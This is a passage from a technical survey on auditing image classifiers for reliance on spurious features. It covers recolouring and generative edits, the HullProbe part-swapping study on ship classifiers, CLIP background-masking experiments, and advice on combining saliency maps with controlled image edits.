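To test the role of the outline, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to the opposite corners of the image. The broken mask has the same area and colour, but its shape no longer reveals the object. An auditor who covers a ruler or a watermark can run a similar test by placing a cover of the same size and colour where there is no artifact.

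### Recolouring and generated edits

Recolouring leaves every outline in place, so it can test for reliance on colour alone. Photographs of unusually coloured objects allow a similar test without editing. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary fruit and 51.3% on fruit in unfamiliar colours, such as yellow eggplants. Real photographs contain no traces of editing, but the two collections may also differ in variety, lighting or background, so colour may not account for the whole 30-point drop. Recolouring the ordinary photographs would better isolate the effect of colour.

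A generative model can make subtler changes, such as giving a face a beard, and usually leaves no visible seams. But it has learned correlations of its own. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a method that added dark patches to some women's chins when it was used to make faces look older, because beards and age go together among the men in the data. If a classifier's output changes after such an edit, the auditor can't tell whether age or the patch caused the change.

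A generator can also fail to produce the images that an audit for spurious correlations most needs, which are those that break the pattern in the data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two methods on combinations of attributes that conflict with the data, such as women with facial hair. One method changed the classifier's answer in 75% of cases, but the hair looked pasted on. The other made more natural images but changed the answer in only 1% of cases, because it mostly left the faces as they were. When used to change a person's gender, this second method kept the length of the hair and removed the make-up.

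Filling a hole with generated content carries the same risk. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a generator might restore a dog's missing snout. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues avoided filling the hole with a learned model and covered it with copies of a strip of the background.

### HullProbe

*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) replaces a part of one object with the same part of another, which avoids leaving blank areas in the image. It studies networks that identify 26 types of ship. Most types differ mainly in their superstructure, such as a bulk carrier's cranes or a container ship's stacks, while the hulls look fairly similar. A network that relies on the hull could fail when the superstructure is hidden.

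Dividing each ship into hull and superstructure, and each of these into three parts along its length, gives six cells. Each cell can be original or replaced, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations, and the network is run on all of them. The influence of a cell is the probability that swapping it changes whether the network classifies the ship correctly, averaged over the states of the other five cells and over several donor ships.

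Swaps leave seams, which could change a prediction by themselves. Mohammad and Younis therefore repeat each swap with a donor of the same type and subtract the result:

$$\text{Inf}^{\text{corr}} = \text{Inf}^{\text{different type}} - \text{Inf}^{\text{same type}}$$

For the middle of the superstructure, this gives 0.284 − 0.177 = 0.107. Averaged over the six cells, the raw influence was 0.18 and the corrected influence was 0.06. Without the control, the auditor would have overestimated the influence of the parts threefold, because about two thirds of the raw effect came from editing traces or ordinary variation between ships of the same type.

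On natural images, the hull had 46% of the corrected influence (95% interval 41% to 52%), which seems high for the less distinctive part. But when an image combined the hull of one type with the superstructure of another, the network predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time and the hull's type only 4.8% of the time. The mismatched hull mostly lowered the network's confidence. The test cannot show whether using the hull is a fault, and for some types of ship it may be reasonable.

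To check the method on a known shortcut, Mohammad and Younis tinted hulls red or blue so that the colour matched one of two labels in 90% of the training images. They trained networks with five methods, four of which aim to reduce reliance on shortcuts. For each network, they measured both how often recolouring the hull changed a correct prediction and what share of the saliency fell on the hull. The table gives averages over three training runs.

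| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate | Grad-CAM share | Integrated gradients share | RISE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37% | 38.9% | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Groups cut to equal size (SUBG) | 42% | 33.5% | 32% | 18% | 12% |
| Extra weight on an earlier network's errors (JTT) | 41% | 34.3% | 36% | 23% | 12% |
| Extra weight on the worst group (GroupDRO) | 60% | 19.6% | 33% | 18% | 12% |
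| Last layer retrained on balanced groups (DFR) | 73% | 12.0% | 31% | 20% | 12% |

From the first row to the last, the flip rate falls by more than two thirds, while the Grad-CAM share falls by less than a tenth. Each share varies by at most 5 points across the five methods. Mohammad and Younis contrast this with the 27-point range of the flip rate, but the two are on different scales, and the small range is a problem only because the shares also rank the networks in the wrong order. GroupDRO's networks have a slightly higher Grad-CAM share than SUBG's, although their flip rate is much lower, and JTT's have the highest share.

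It is doubtful that RISE locates the shortcut, although the paper concludes that all three saliency methods do. The hull covers about 12% of the image, so an even map would also place about 12% of its saliency there. The area-corrected share is about 1.0 for RISE, 1.5 to 1.9 for integrated gradients and 2.6 to 3.0 for Grad-CAM.

Higher flip rates went with lower worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of −0.97 across 35 combinations of shortcut, training method and random seed. These combinations include two other recolouring shortcuts, a tinted background and a watermark too small for the networks to learn. In a second experiment, the shortcut was a particular ship's hull, which Mohammad and Younis swapped for another. The correlation there was −0.94 across 45 combinations.

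Part of this agreement follows from how the measures are defined, because recolouring a correctly classified ship can move it into the group where colour suggests the wrong label, and worst-group accuracy is usually the accuracy on such a group. A harder test used hulls from a type of ship that the network had never seen. The flip rate then fell only from 23% with ordinary training to 12% with DFR, compared with 79% to 8% for the hulls used in training. The two flip rates still had a correlation of 0.73 across training methods.

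Both main correlations also use raw flip rates, so they don't validate the same-type correction behind the 46% figure. The correction assumes that swaps between types leave no worse traces than swaps within a type. In a check with 61 ships, donors with badly matching shapes barely changed the corrected hull share. This supports the assumption, but the intervals were wide.

Mohammad and Younis then applied the test to six methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts without group labels. None measurably lowered the hull's share of the influence on natural images, in an audit that could detect changes of about 4 points. Training with swapped backgrounds raised that share by 7 points, perhaps because a network that can't use the sea relies more on the whole vessel. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates this kind of training, using a generator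 to fill in the backgrounds. Anyone who uses it should test other features afterwards, since less reliance on the background could mean more reliance on something else.

HullProbe works for few kinds of object, because every instance must have the same small set of parts in corresponding positions, as ships and cars do when seen from the side. Animals and people change shape too much.

### Masking and varying images for CLIP

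*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) combines masking with changed backgrounds to study CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. The paper's method, CCI, groups the patches of an image by the similarity of their internal features, with one group for the bird and another for the water, for example. It then blocks the network's attention to one group at a time, at every layer, and records how far the similarity between image and text falls. This avoids blacked-out areas because the pixels stay the same. The drops also provide a saliency map made of whole regions.

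An error counts here as background-driven if the saliency map for the predicted class overlaps mainly with the background. CounterAnimals is a set of animal photographs with an easy half and a hard half, which is meant to show animals in unusual places. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but by this measure only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. That is 2.0% and 3.4% of all images, so backgrounds explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the halves. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as jaguars and cheetahs. A drop in accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on the background, unless the collection controls for everything else that changed.

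Their own dataset, COVAR, offers more control. An image-editing model put 50 photographs from each of 33 classes into 20 settings, and further versions changed the size, viewpoint or orientation. The new backgrounds lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 24 points, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. COVAR has no equivalent of the same-class backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*, so an unknown part of the drop comes from the editing.

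Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models. On the images with new backgrounds, the background caused between 14% and 36% of a model's errors, and accuracy was a poor predictor of this share. The model with the lowest share was the least accurate, at 47.9%, while the model with the highest share had an accuracy of 54.8%.

Changing the size of the object had the largest effect. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and background-driven errors rose from about 7% of all images to about 25%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, but the background's share of the errors barely changed. A model may well rely more on the background when the object is small. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not correct for area, so part of the increase could come from the background filling more of the image.

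### Dividing the work in an audit

Every test in this section requires somebody to decide what to change, and saliency statistics can supply candidates. An auditor can compute maps for a whole test set without knowing what is wrong, then inspect the images with the lowest object shares or the clusters of similar maps. The water behind ships and the web behind the garden spider were found this way. The maps only have to be right often enough for a person to notice the feature, which is much easier than ranking models by how much they rely on it.

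Once the auditor can name the feature, changing it gives a better estimate of its effect than a saliency map does. Adding a ruler to images without one and removing it from images that have one can give different results, so making both edits is more informative than making only one. If either of two clues is enough for a prediction, the network may keep that prediction when it loses one of them. Logit differences often reveal this reliance when the flip rate does not. Each edit also needs a control, such as a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image or a donor image of the same class.

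The precision of the flip rate depends on the number of images. With 200 images and a flip rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 percentage points either way. That is narrow enough to recognise a serious problem but too wide to compare two similar models.

An auditor should test for reliance on colour casts and brightness even if the maps show no sign of it, since both are easy to alter in every test image. If the object share is low, the auditor should test the model on altered images before anyone retrains it. In the traffic-sign experiments, matching backgrounds changed the shares noticeably but hardly changed accuracy.

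If the auditor retrains the model, they should use the same image test to judge whether the repair worked, because even the best repair of the tinted-hull networks barely changed their Grad-CAM maps.
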